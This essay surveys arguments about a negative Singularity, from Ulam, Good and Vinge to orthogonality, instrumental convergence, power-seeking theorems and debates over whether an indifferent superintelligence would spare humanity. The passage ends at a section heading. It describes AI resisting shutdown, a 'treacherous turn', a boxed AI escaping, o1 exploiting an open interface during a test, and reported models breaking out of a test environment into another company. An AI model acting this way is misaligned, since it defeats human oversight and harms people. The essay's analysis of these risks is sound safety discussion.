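# The negative Singularity: an indifferent superintelligence, and whether fear of it helps or hinders safety work

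## What the Singularity means and how it could go badly

The Singularity is a point at which machines become more intelligent than people, after which people can no longer predict or steer human affairs as they did before. In a negative Singularity, the machines override human interests. In the extreme case humans go extinct, but they might also survive with no say in what happens to them. The usual argument for expecting such an outcome assumes that the machines would be indifferent to people rather than hostile, with goals that give human welfare no weight for its own sake.

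People disagree about whether this danger is real, and about whether frightening people with it does any good. Fear might bring money and attention to safety work, meaning the technical research, testing, company practice and law that aim to prevent serious harm from AI. It might also discredit that work or speed up the AI race that alarms people. Someone can think the danger is real but the alarm harmful, or think the danger is remote but welcome a little alarm because it encourages ordinary caution.

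### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which an equation goes to infinity and its results stop being meaningful. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* gives the centre of a black hole as the physical example. The application to human history goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article published after von Neumann's death in 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

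Ulam wrote only one sentence on the subject, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. The sentence is his own summary of a conversation with von Neumann, although *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter by the futurist group Transpolitica, presents it as von Neumann's words.

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing in the Second World War, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people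 can, and that machine could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the argument nearly always drop this condition and the opening sentence. Barrat also found that Good changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, written for a prize ceremony but not read aloud there, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

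Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't support that certainty. Even if a machine can improve on itself, each further improvement may be harder than the last. Suppose each redesign after the first adds a fixed fraction r of the previous gain in ability. If r is one half, all the redesigns together never add more than twice the first gain, and growth soon levels off. If r is 0.9, the limit is ten times the first gain, which might still carry the machine well past any human being. Growth has no ceiling only if r is one or more. Good's definition doesn't determine the value of r, and real progress need not follow such a simple rule.

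In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) granted that the easiest improvements come first and that diminishing returns work against the feedback from self-improvement. They still expected a fast rise in intelligence because they thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed.

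Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the arrival of the machine Good had described, first in a 1983 magazine piece. He developed the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

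For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the creation of minds greater than human. Without them, he thought, the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. Such a mind might be a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", a person very closely linked to a computer, or a human brain improved by biologists. He compared people with animals, which adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials far faster still would surpass people roughly as people surpass animals, and that forecasts based on human experience would then stop working.

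Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, which is that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest, given how people treat animals. He still hoped that people could influence how the Singularity began, and he looked for a safer route in machines that strengthen human minds.

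### A happy event, then a good or a bad one

Even so, the word sounded like good news for years. According to SF Encyclopedia, most people expected a kind of transcendence without the mysticism. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds". The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the hopeful version in 2005 with his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) summarises Kurzweil as agreeing with Vinge that AI would exceed human intelligence, but adding that people would merge with the machines and leave behind the limits of their bodies and brains. If people and superintelligent machines become the same beings, the question of how the machines would treat people hardly comes up.

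The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in San Francisco that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, at first talked in much the same way. On its early web pages, the institute wrote of "the Singularity" with no adjective and assumed the result would be good. It argued that a dedicated effort might bring the Singularity about a few years sooner and so save millions of lives.

The science fiction writer David Brin was one of those who distinguished a "positive singularity" from a "negative singularity", in an article that Transpolitica dates to 2004. In the positive version, ordinary people get every chance to share in the advances, and nobody forces them to. In the negative version, technology also leaps ahead, but in ways that people now alive would find loathsome. Brin held that nobody could prove either path more likely. His negative singularity covers more than machines overriding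 people, since humans could bring about a loathsome future by themselves.

The institute did the most to make the distinction between a positive and a negative Singularity common. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, and said they wanted to make its consequences good. They wrote of improving "the odds of a positive Singularity", which implies that a negative one is possible. By about then, the institute's sympathisers were remarking that readers no longer took the word "Singularity" on its own to promise a good outcome.

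In 2026, people again used the word "Singularity" loosely. Kahn lists several technology executives who said that it had begun or was close. According to Kahn, they meant that AI was driving change faster than people could keep up. One of them was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the published text of his October lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Clark quotes Vinge's essay and declares that the Singularity is here (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). His evidence was a speed-up in science, which falls well short of machines that surpass people at everything.

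Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected it to be "hugely positive" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026). On a strict definition, he cannot have been right both times. Such announcements are better read as descriptions of how fast progress feels inside the companies than as news that a threshold has been passed.

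### Indifference and malice

A digger driver on a building site has nothing against the ants whose nest is in the middle of it. He may not know the nest is there, but he will destroy it even if he does, because the plans put foundations in that spot and make no provision for ants. Moving the nest first would take very little effort, but somebody would have to care enough to do it.

Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point about machines under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They worried that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive, and they dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines would rebel because they resented their low status. A superintelligent system with control of robots might gather all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If that energy served its goals better elsewhere than in keeping people alive, people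 would probably die, whether or not the system felt anything about them.

The obvious weakness in the comparison with ants is that people design AI systems, while ants did not design the builders. People also choose what to train the systems on and can test them before release, so they have a chance to give them some concern for people. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. The definition includes goals as well as conduct because a system with the wrong goals might still behave well while it is weak or being watched.

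A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking that matters. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels only at chess. Good's earlier term, "ultraintelligent machine", means nearly the same thing.

Alignment concerns the goals that machines pursue. A managed Singularity, which is a description more than a fixed term, is broader because people would also deliberately shape the timing and the safeguards. Altman's proposal of December 2026 is a recent example. Stanciuc reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI may improve itself, a conclusion he said he reached with regret because he tends to favour speed. Such limits would give people more time, but would not by themselves make any system care about people.

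### Four claims to judge one by one

The public version of the warning about a negative Singularity combines four claims that require quite different evidence.

The first is that people will build superintelligence at all, which is no longer a remote speculation. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which Kahn says dealt with more than 370 open problems, and Clark says that AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of engineers. ABC News reported that in July two OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test. An expert cited in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) objected that the break-in does not prove a Singularity. That is fair, but the evidence now comes from real systems,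 while Good had to imagine his machines.

The next claim is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people unless its makers succeeded in aligning it. This claim rests on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, are useful for very different goals. People disagree sharply about how far either idea applies to systems that learn from human writing.

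Another claim is that such a system could override people who tried to stop it. Intelligence is not the same as power, and Yudkowsky and colleagues assumed a machine with access to data networks and robots. Vinge thought that even a locked-up machine would get out. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute that passed outside, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that would also free them. The argument has force if speed of thought matters most, but less if the prisoner needs facts that only slow experiments in the outside world can supply.

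The danger requires all three of these claims to hold, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, a reader who thought superintelligence 80% likely, indifference 50% likely if it came, and successful override 50% likely if it was indifferent would put the overall risk at 20%. Someone can therefore doubt every claim and still end up with a risk far higher than people accept when they fly.

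Whether public fear of all this is useful is a separate question, and it doesn't belong in the multiplication. It concerns how voters, engineers, companies and governments behave when someone alarms them. Vinge was pessimistic here too. He wrote that even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the Singularity, work towards it would continue, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. If he was right, fear cannot stop this work. But even without a ban, it could lead people to fund research into making the machines safe, or persuade a company to test a model for another month.

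## Why a superintelligence might not care about people

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced new web pages that gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). About seven years later, he concluded that the machine he had been planning would have killed everybody. His reasons contain much of the case for expecting a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, and others supplied most of the rest.

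### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument he believed in 1997. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it and need a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe people out was claiming either that wiping them out would be right or that nothing is right or wrong.

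Part of this argument is sound arithmetic. Suppose life has a meaning with probability p, and that building the machine would then be better than not building it by an amount D. The expected advantage of building it is p × D + (1 − p) × 0, so the choice depends only on whether D is positive. But the calculation gives no reason to think it is. The young Yudkowsky thought so because he assumed, without noticing, that any mind that works out what it should do will then do it.

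By 2001 he was less sure. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he described how engineers might design a benevolent machine and how its psychology might differ from a human one. He still saw this as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls being unsure at the time whether a superintelligence that turned everything within its reach into paperclips was possible.

He settled the matter through a science fiction story that he never finished. Its plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the imaginary effect gave him a third case. All three make a few outcomes likely out of a vast number of possible ones, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without thinking about them, so a process can steer events powerfully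 without understanding whether the result is worth having.

Yudkowsky then pictured an AI system in the same way. It has a model that predicts the likely results of possible actions, and a utility function that scores every result. The system takes whichever action leads to the highest score. If someone changes the scores, it will pursue a different result just as capably. When he re-examined his 1997 design, he decided that it would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. He is vague about when he realized this, but he counts six years of error from 1997.

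### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the paperclip example famous. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team might build it by making a bad mistake when designing its goals. The superintelligence would turn the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist every attempt to change its goal. The paperclips stand for any goal that uses up matter and energy and makes no mention of people.

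The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Chess programs offer some support for it, because if a programmer reverses the sign of the score in a strong program, the same search will look for the quickest way to lose. The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A system whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent.

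Some people still hold Yudkowsky's old assumption that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act accordingly. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), traced the disagreement to Hume and Kant. In Hume's view, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want, so a highly intelligent machine might have any goal. Kant thought that a fully rational being recognises moral duties and has reason to follow them. If Kant was right, greater intelligence should bring better values, and the orthogonality thesis fails for superintelligent machines.

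Bostrom agreed that, insofar as ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence could do it better than people can, but he thought its designers would have to supply the motivation to act on the answers. Human behavior gives some support to his view, since clever people often accept a moral argument and don't change what they do, though people may be a poor guide to other minds. Even a machine that did act on moral truths might not be safe for people, because nobody knows what those truths would require of it. It might conclude that humans take up room that happier or wiser beings could use. If Kant has a one-in-four chance of being right, and people would be safe if he is, that removes only a quarter of the risk.

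A more serious limitation of the thesis is that it covers only which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so they are not choosing goals at random.

Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, tried to fill this gap on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. He argued that a system can do mostly what its makers want during training even if its goals differ slightly from theirs, and that these differences can become very large once the system is more capable. He compared this to human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet things led them to useful food, but modern technology lets people satisfy that taste in ways that do their bodies no good. The analogy makes the problem believable but doesn't show how common it will be. Unlike natural selection, developers can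 test a model and train it again to correct the results, although tests of a weak system may not predict how a much stronger one will behave.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have no reason to change its top goal. Someone who wants X above everything else will avoid becoming a person who wants Y, because X would then be less likely to happen. He meant this as reassurance that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it is equally a reason to expect an indifferent one to stay indifferent. However, he applied the argument only to machines with a definite top goal, and he noted that human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have one. Present AI systems may be closer to the human case, because nobody writes a top goal into a large neural network.

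Despite the paperclip example, Bostrom concluded in the 2003 paper that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He feared that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and he thought a superintelligence could protect them from that. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence.

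### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

A machine whose goal leaves people out could still harm them by the way it pursues that goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave reasons to expect this in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Such systems will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. People now call this idea instrumental convergence.

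Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so a robot able to foresee this has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added other precautions. A system might harden its body, store copies of its data in different places, guard against hackers and watch for people trying to deceive it. It would protect its utility function most carefully. If someone tried to make the chess robot value draughts as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

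Omohundro's chess robot defends itself only so that it can play more chess. His argument therefore avoids the complaint, made by the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, that such stories give machines a human lust for domination. But it assumes that the robot can plan, knows it is a machine with an off switch, and operates in a world where computing power is for sale.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the set of moves it searches. More computing power would therefore never lead it to break into a bank, because that is not one of the moves. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, however strong they get. The argument is much less reassuring about a system that people have connected to a computer and told to get something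 done, because the options it searches include many actions in the real world.

OpenAI found a small example in 2024 while testing o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The testers asked it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. None of this involved self-preservation or an interest in power for its own sake, but it shows that a system can pursue its goal in a way its testers didn't have in mind.

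In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the claim that the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead of everyone else to decide what happened to them. He thought catastrophe was the default outcome if its goals left people out, as a great many possible goals do, and if nearly all such goals called for more resources. He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system that behaved well while weak stops cooperating once its makers can no longer switch it off. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, had already named the prediction of catastrophe the "Scary Idea" and thought near-certainty about it unjustified.

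### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these claims fit together. An AI system can gain 10 units of whatever it values by taking land that people need. Fighting them for the land would cost it c. If it leaves them alone it can go on trading with them, which is worth t, and it also puts a weight w on their survival. The system takes the land if

10 − c > w + t.

Indifference means that w = 0. Suppose the system is still fairly weak, so it would lose 6 units in a fight, and it depends on human workers, so trade is worth 5. Taking the land would bring in 4 units and leaving it alone would bring in 5, so the system leaves people in peace and seems considerate to anybody watching.

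Now suppose the system becomes more capable. People can do less to hurt it, so c falls to 1. It can build machines to do most of what the workers did, so t falls to 0.5. Taking the land is now worth 9 units to the system, and leaving it is worth 0.5. The system therefore takes the land, although its attitude to people hasn't changed. It would have left the land only if it had put a weight of at least 8.5 on people's survival.

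Each of these changes is uncertain. The cost c might stay high if people had capable AI systems of their own to defend them. Trade might keep its value for longer than expected, and the system might have so many better options that taking people's land would not be worth the effort. But while w is zero, people's safety depends entirely on their strength and usefulness, and both probably decline as machines improve.

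Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the problem in more general terms in 2014. When a system optimises a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a planner might have to divide 100 hectares between factories and homes, with instructions to maximise factory output. If every extra hectare raises output even a little, the planner will leave no land for homes, because the instructions give homes no value. This result depends on homes and factories competing for the same land. The planner has no reason to change things that don't affect output, such as the colour of the front doors. The fear is that a superintelligence could use any matter and energy it found, so almost everything would affect how well it met its goal.

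### Would it need people?

Every AI system that exists today needs people to run the power stations and repair the machines, as many people point out, so an early attack on humanity would be self-defeating. How long this stays true depends on robotics, which could take years to catch up with machine thinking. But a system that expected the dependence to end could wait until it did.

Economists have a subtler version of the objection. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, so even the less productive country has something worth buying. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either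 batch. If each country wants 30 of both and makes them itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, it works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

Yudkowsky does not dispute the law, but points out that it assumes both parties continue to exist and keep what they own. The law did not protect horses when cars arrived, since a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. Nor did it stop Europeans from taking land in the Americas, because the land was often worth more to them than trade with its inhabitants. In the worked example, Ricardo shows that t is greater than zero, but people would need it to be greater than 10 − c.

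In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares adds that a capable enough system will stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He suggests that humans still keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's ingredients into anything more useful. Horses are still around mainly because some people like them, which brings the discussion back to w.

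### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro's argument was informal, but later researchers proved related results mathematically. In 2016 Soares and a colleague proved some results about instrumental convergence in a toy model, and Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues proved much more general ones in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Turner and his colleagues modelled the world as a collection of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward attached to each state. An optimal agent follows the path with the greatest reward. They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent starting there could do on average, across many different ways of assigning rewards.

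A fork in a road illustrates the basic idea. The left turn leads to a single final state, in which the agent is switched off. The right turn leads to a room with three doors, each opening on a different final state. If four different rewards are assigned at random to the four final states, the best reward has a three in four chance of being on the right, in which case the agent turns right and avoids being switched off. With 999 doors, it would turn right 99.9% of the time. The agent does this because most of the possible final states are on the right, not because it fears being switched off.

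The theorems extend this to much more complicated worlds. Whenever the choices in one direction include an equivalent of every choice in the other, most ways of shuffling the rewards will favour the direction with more choices, at least for an agent that optimises for the long run. The theorems assume that the agent behaves optimally, that it understands its world completely, and that the different assignments of rewards count equally. But developers try to choose rewards that produce a helpful assistant, so a result about "most reward functions" may apply to very few of the systems that anybody builds.

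In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined how much of Bostrom's conclusion such results can support. He used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to make. He found that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or to improve itself, and concluded that rationality alone gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

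In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad raises five difficulties for the leading power-seeking theorems. The broad problem is that the theorems count keeping options open as seeking power, which is far short of disempowering humanity. An agent in the fork example "seeks power" by turning right, and a person does so by taking a job that leaves several careers open. To conclude that an agent would take over the world, one must also assume that a takeover is possible, that it would serve the agent's goals better than any milder course, and that the agent would see this and carry it through. The theorems are good evidence that avoiding shutdown needs no special explanation in a planning system, but they provide hardly any evidence about how far such a system would go.

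### The dispute over cheap mercy

Suppose a superintelligence gets everything it needs to ignore human wishes. It would have the whole solar system to work with, and later perhaps many others, so it would lose almost nothing by letting people keep one small planet. Some people who want AI to advance quickly conclude that it would leave the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay responds to the argument that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because it would lose so little by doing so. A very advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc 6,400 kilometres in radius. The share of sunlight that reaches it is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius, the Earth's distance from the Sun. That share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.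 A superintelligence that left a gap in its collectors for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger for a purpose that doesn't interest him, because being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. Yudkowsky adds that if a superintelligence did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for the whole species, a small fraction of even the sunlight that reaches Earth.

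This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system, because if w is exactly zero, even a tiny gain counts. Soares made the same point about the plants and animals on the Earth's surface. The Sun has far more energy than they do, but an indifferent system can use both.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asked Soares in a comment on his essay why w should be exactly zero. Christiano guessed that killing everybody would increase an AI system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the planet habitable during a rapid industrial expansion might delay the system by about a month. He argued that even a very faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh such small differences in resources and time, so the debate should be about faint preferences.

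Christiano thought there were many ways a machine might come to care slightly about people. People spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on protecting nature, being kind to strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Preferences form in messy ways, and AI systems will have spent their whole existence dealing with the civilisation that made them. He could see how someone might put the chance of such slight concern as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

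He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he expected most of that danger to come from causes other than indifference. AI systems might fight one another, and the side that paused to protect people could lose. A system barely strong enough to take over might kill people because it had no safer way to control them, or a system might have plans for the Earth in particular.

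Soares replied that his essay was about what happens if a system is utterly indifferent, and that whether it would be indifferent was a separate matter. He believes that making a machine care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He accepted that a system might well care a little about something rather like humans, but it might then prefer an improved version of them and discard the originals, much as people who set out to preserve a wild landscape often rearrange it to suit their own taste.

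Soares had also given a reason unrelated to energy for a superintelligence to kill people. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, and the next one could be a real rival. Another participant replied that guarding people would also take few resources. Several superintelligent guards for every human would need little compared with the food and warmth the humans need, and all of it together would be far less than a trillionth of the total resources. That seems right for a system that already has control, but not for one still struggling to gain it.

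A later exchange showed that "caring slightly" is ambiguous. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a tiny concern for people would usually be enough for an AI to spare them during an industrial expansion. One commenter objected that an AI with a slight preference for something might devote no resources to it, just as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a little for people's sake, and that humans often care in this way.

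Under the earlier inequality, whether people keep their sunlight can depend on what "caring slightly" means. Let the 10 units be the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so that all the Sun's light is worth about 22 billion units. Suppose the system is so powerful that c and t are both close to zero. If caring slightly means being willing to give up a billionth of everything for people, then w is about 22, which is more than 10, and people keep their sunlight. If it means valuing people a hundredth as much as the best other use of the same sunlight, then w is 0.1 and they lose it. Humans often behave in the first way, at least towards things they have noticed, but nobody knows which description would fit a superintelligence.

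Greenblatt made estimates that he described as speculative and quickly made. He thought it about 85% likely that an AI system which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a small motivation would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that the system would have such a motivation and that it would be enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself, and from systems that actively wanted to harm people, he arrived at a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over, with about half of all living people dying on average. He also agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that everybody would die if such systems had all the power, no concern for people and no outside incentive to spare them.

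The disagreement affects what people can honestly tell the public. One of Soares's critics argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic said that telling them they will almost certainly die, if the real chance is nearer to half, would be like a climate campaigner claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anybody, because he thought most people would count every plausible future he could see after such a takeover as death. On either view, people would have lost control of their future, which is enough for a negative Singularity.

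Yudkowsky argues that if a company built an easygoing superintelligence, one that collected a few gigawatts and then stopped, it would regard the system as a failure and build a more energetic one. He points out that the strongest chess programs try to hold on to every pawn, and that it would take extra work to make one that occasionally let its opponent take one. A lazy system might even build a hard-working successor, he adds, since delegation is an easy way to get things done. The commercial argument is convincing, because companies do want systems that persist with difficult problems. But persisting at an assigned task is quite different from seeking unlimited sunlight, and companies would have good reason to pay only for the persistence.

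### One system or many?

These arguments assume that nobody is left to restrain the system, or the group of systems acting together. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted this would happen. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a shared blog in 2008, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a comic-book sound effect, used here to mean a machine's sudden leap in ability.

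Hanson argued from economic history that no single AI system would pull far ahead of the others. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but neither let the village or firm that started it take over the world. Most useful innovations are small, and they spread because people sell them, copy them or hire away the workers who know about them. Hanson expected AI to improve in the same way, through many contributions from across the economy. He thought machines would live under the same system of law and property as people, and would hesitate to break it because they also relied on it to deal with one another.

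Yudkowsky thought economic history was the wrong place to look, since human brains had stayed much the same throughout it. He noted that, earlier, fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that went to the Moon. A machine that could redesign itself might go through many such changes inside one laboratory before anyone had time to copy them. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons in the reactor was 1.0006 times as large as the last, which was enough to double its output every couple of minutes. If the ratio had been just below one, the reaction would have died away. The comparison shows why a process can look harmless until shortly before it runs out of control, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence has such a threshold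 or where it would be.

Since then, several companies have advanced more or less together and their methods have spread quickly, which supports Hanson on an important point. Yudkowsky has been closer on another, because general learning methods have achieved more than collecting separate skills and facts. Neither point settles what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, when a lead of a few months might matter much more than it does now.

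Even in Hanson's picture of a world with many AI systems, people are protected only if some of those systems have reason to take their side. Property law might give them one, but groups of powerful people have often followed strict rules among themselves while taking what they liked from outsiders. Christiano thought conflict among powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Delaying for a month for the sake of people could be fatal to a system at war, though it would be trivial for one with no rivals.

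The two men also disagreed about what people should do. If one machine may decide everything, it makes sense to try to build it first and give it good goals. During the debate, this plan was described as a declaration of total war on the rest of humanity. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky called that description unfair and inaccurate. He described himself as strongly individualistic and said that his most painful memories were of other people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. He hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world and then leave people to run their own lives.

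## Plans for a managed Singularity, 1993 to 2014

Few people who wrote about the Singularity in these years thought anyone could prevent it. The computer scientist Bill Joy called for giving up some of the research, but most writers expected that if one country stopped, others would continue. They looked for ways to influence how the Singularity happened. Vernor Vinge wanted to improve human minds, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to give the first superintelligence good goals. Nick Bostrom hoped to change the order in which technologies arrive, and Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would hold back other machines.

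### Improving human minds

Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche. Nobody can stop an avalanche, but small things can set one off, so the people who start the Singularity may have some influence over how it goes. He rejected locking a superintelligence up, and he also distrusted built-in rules like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous, unrestricted machines.

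He preferred what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more intelligent. He expected this to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the human brain already works and AI researchers would first have to find out how. Many of his suggestions were modest, such as admitting teams of a person and a computer to chess tournaments, and designing decision software that took guidance from its user as well as giving it. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus.

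Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove a clearly safer route, but he admitted that it hadn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human being. Amplification addresses indifference, because an improved person starts out caring about other people, but that person may also start out wanting to dominate them.

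The machine part of such a mind might also outgrow the human part. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals up to then, reports that even Ray Kurzweil, who favoured connecting brains to computers, expected it to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Suppose a brain and the computer attached to it start out equally powerful, and the computer doubles in power every year. After ten years the brain supplies one part in 1,025 of the total. This would matter only if the brain stopped choosing the goals, which might happen once the computer was doing nearly all the thinking.

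Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising form of enhancement was uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer. An uploaded team of trusted researchers could run at high speed, giving them years of thinking time to solve the other problems. The team would also gain enormous power over everyone else, so people would have to be very sure they could trust it.

### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

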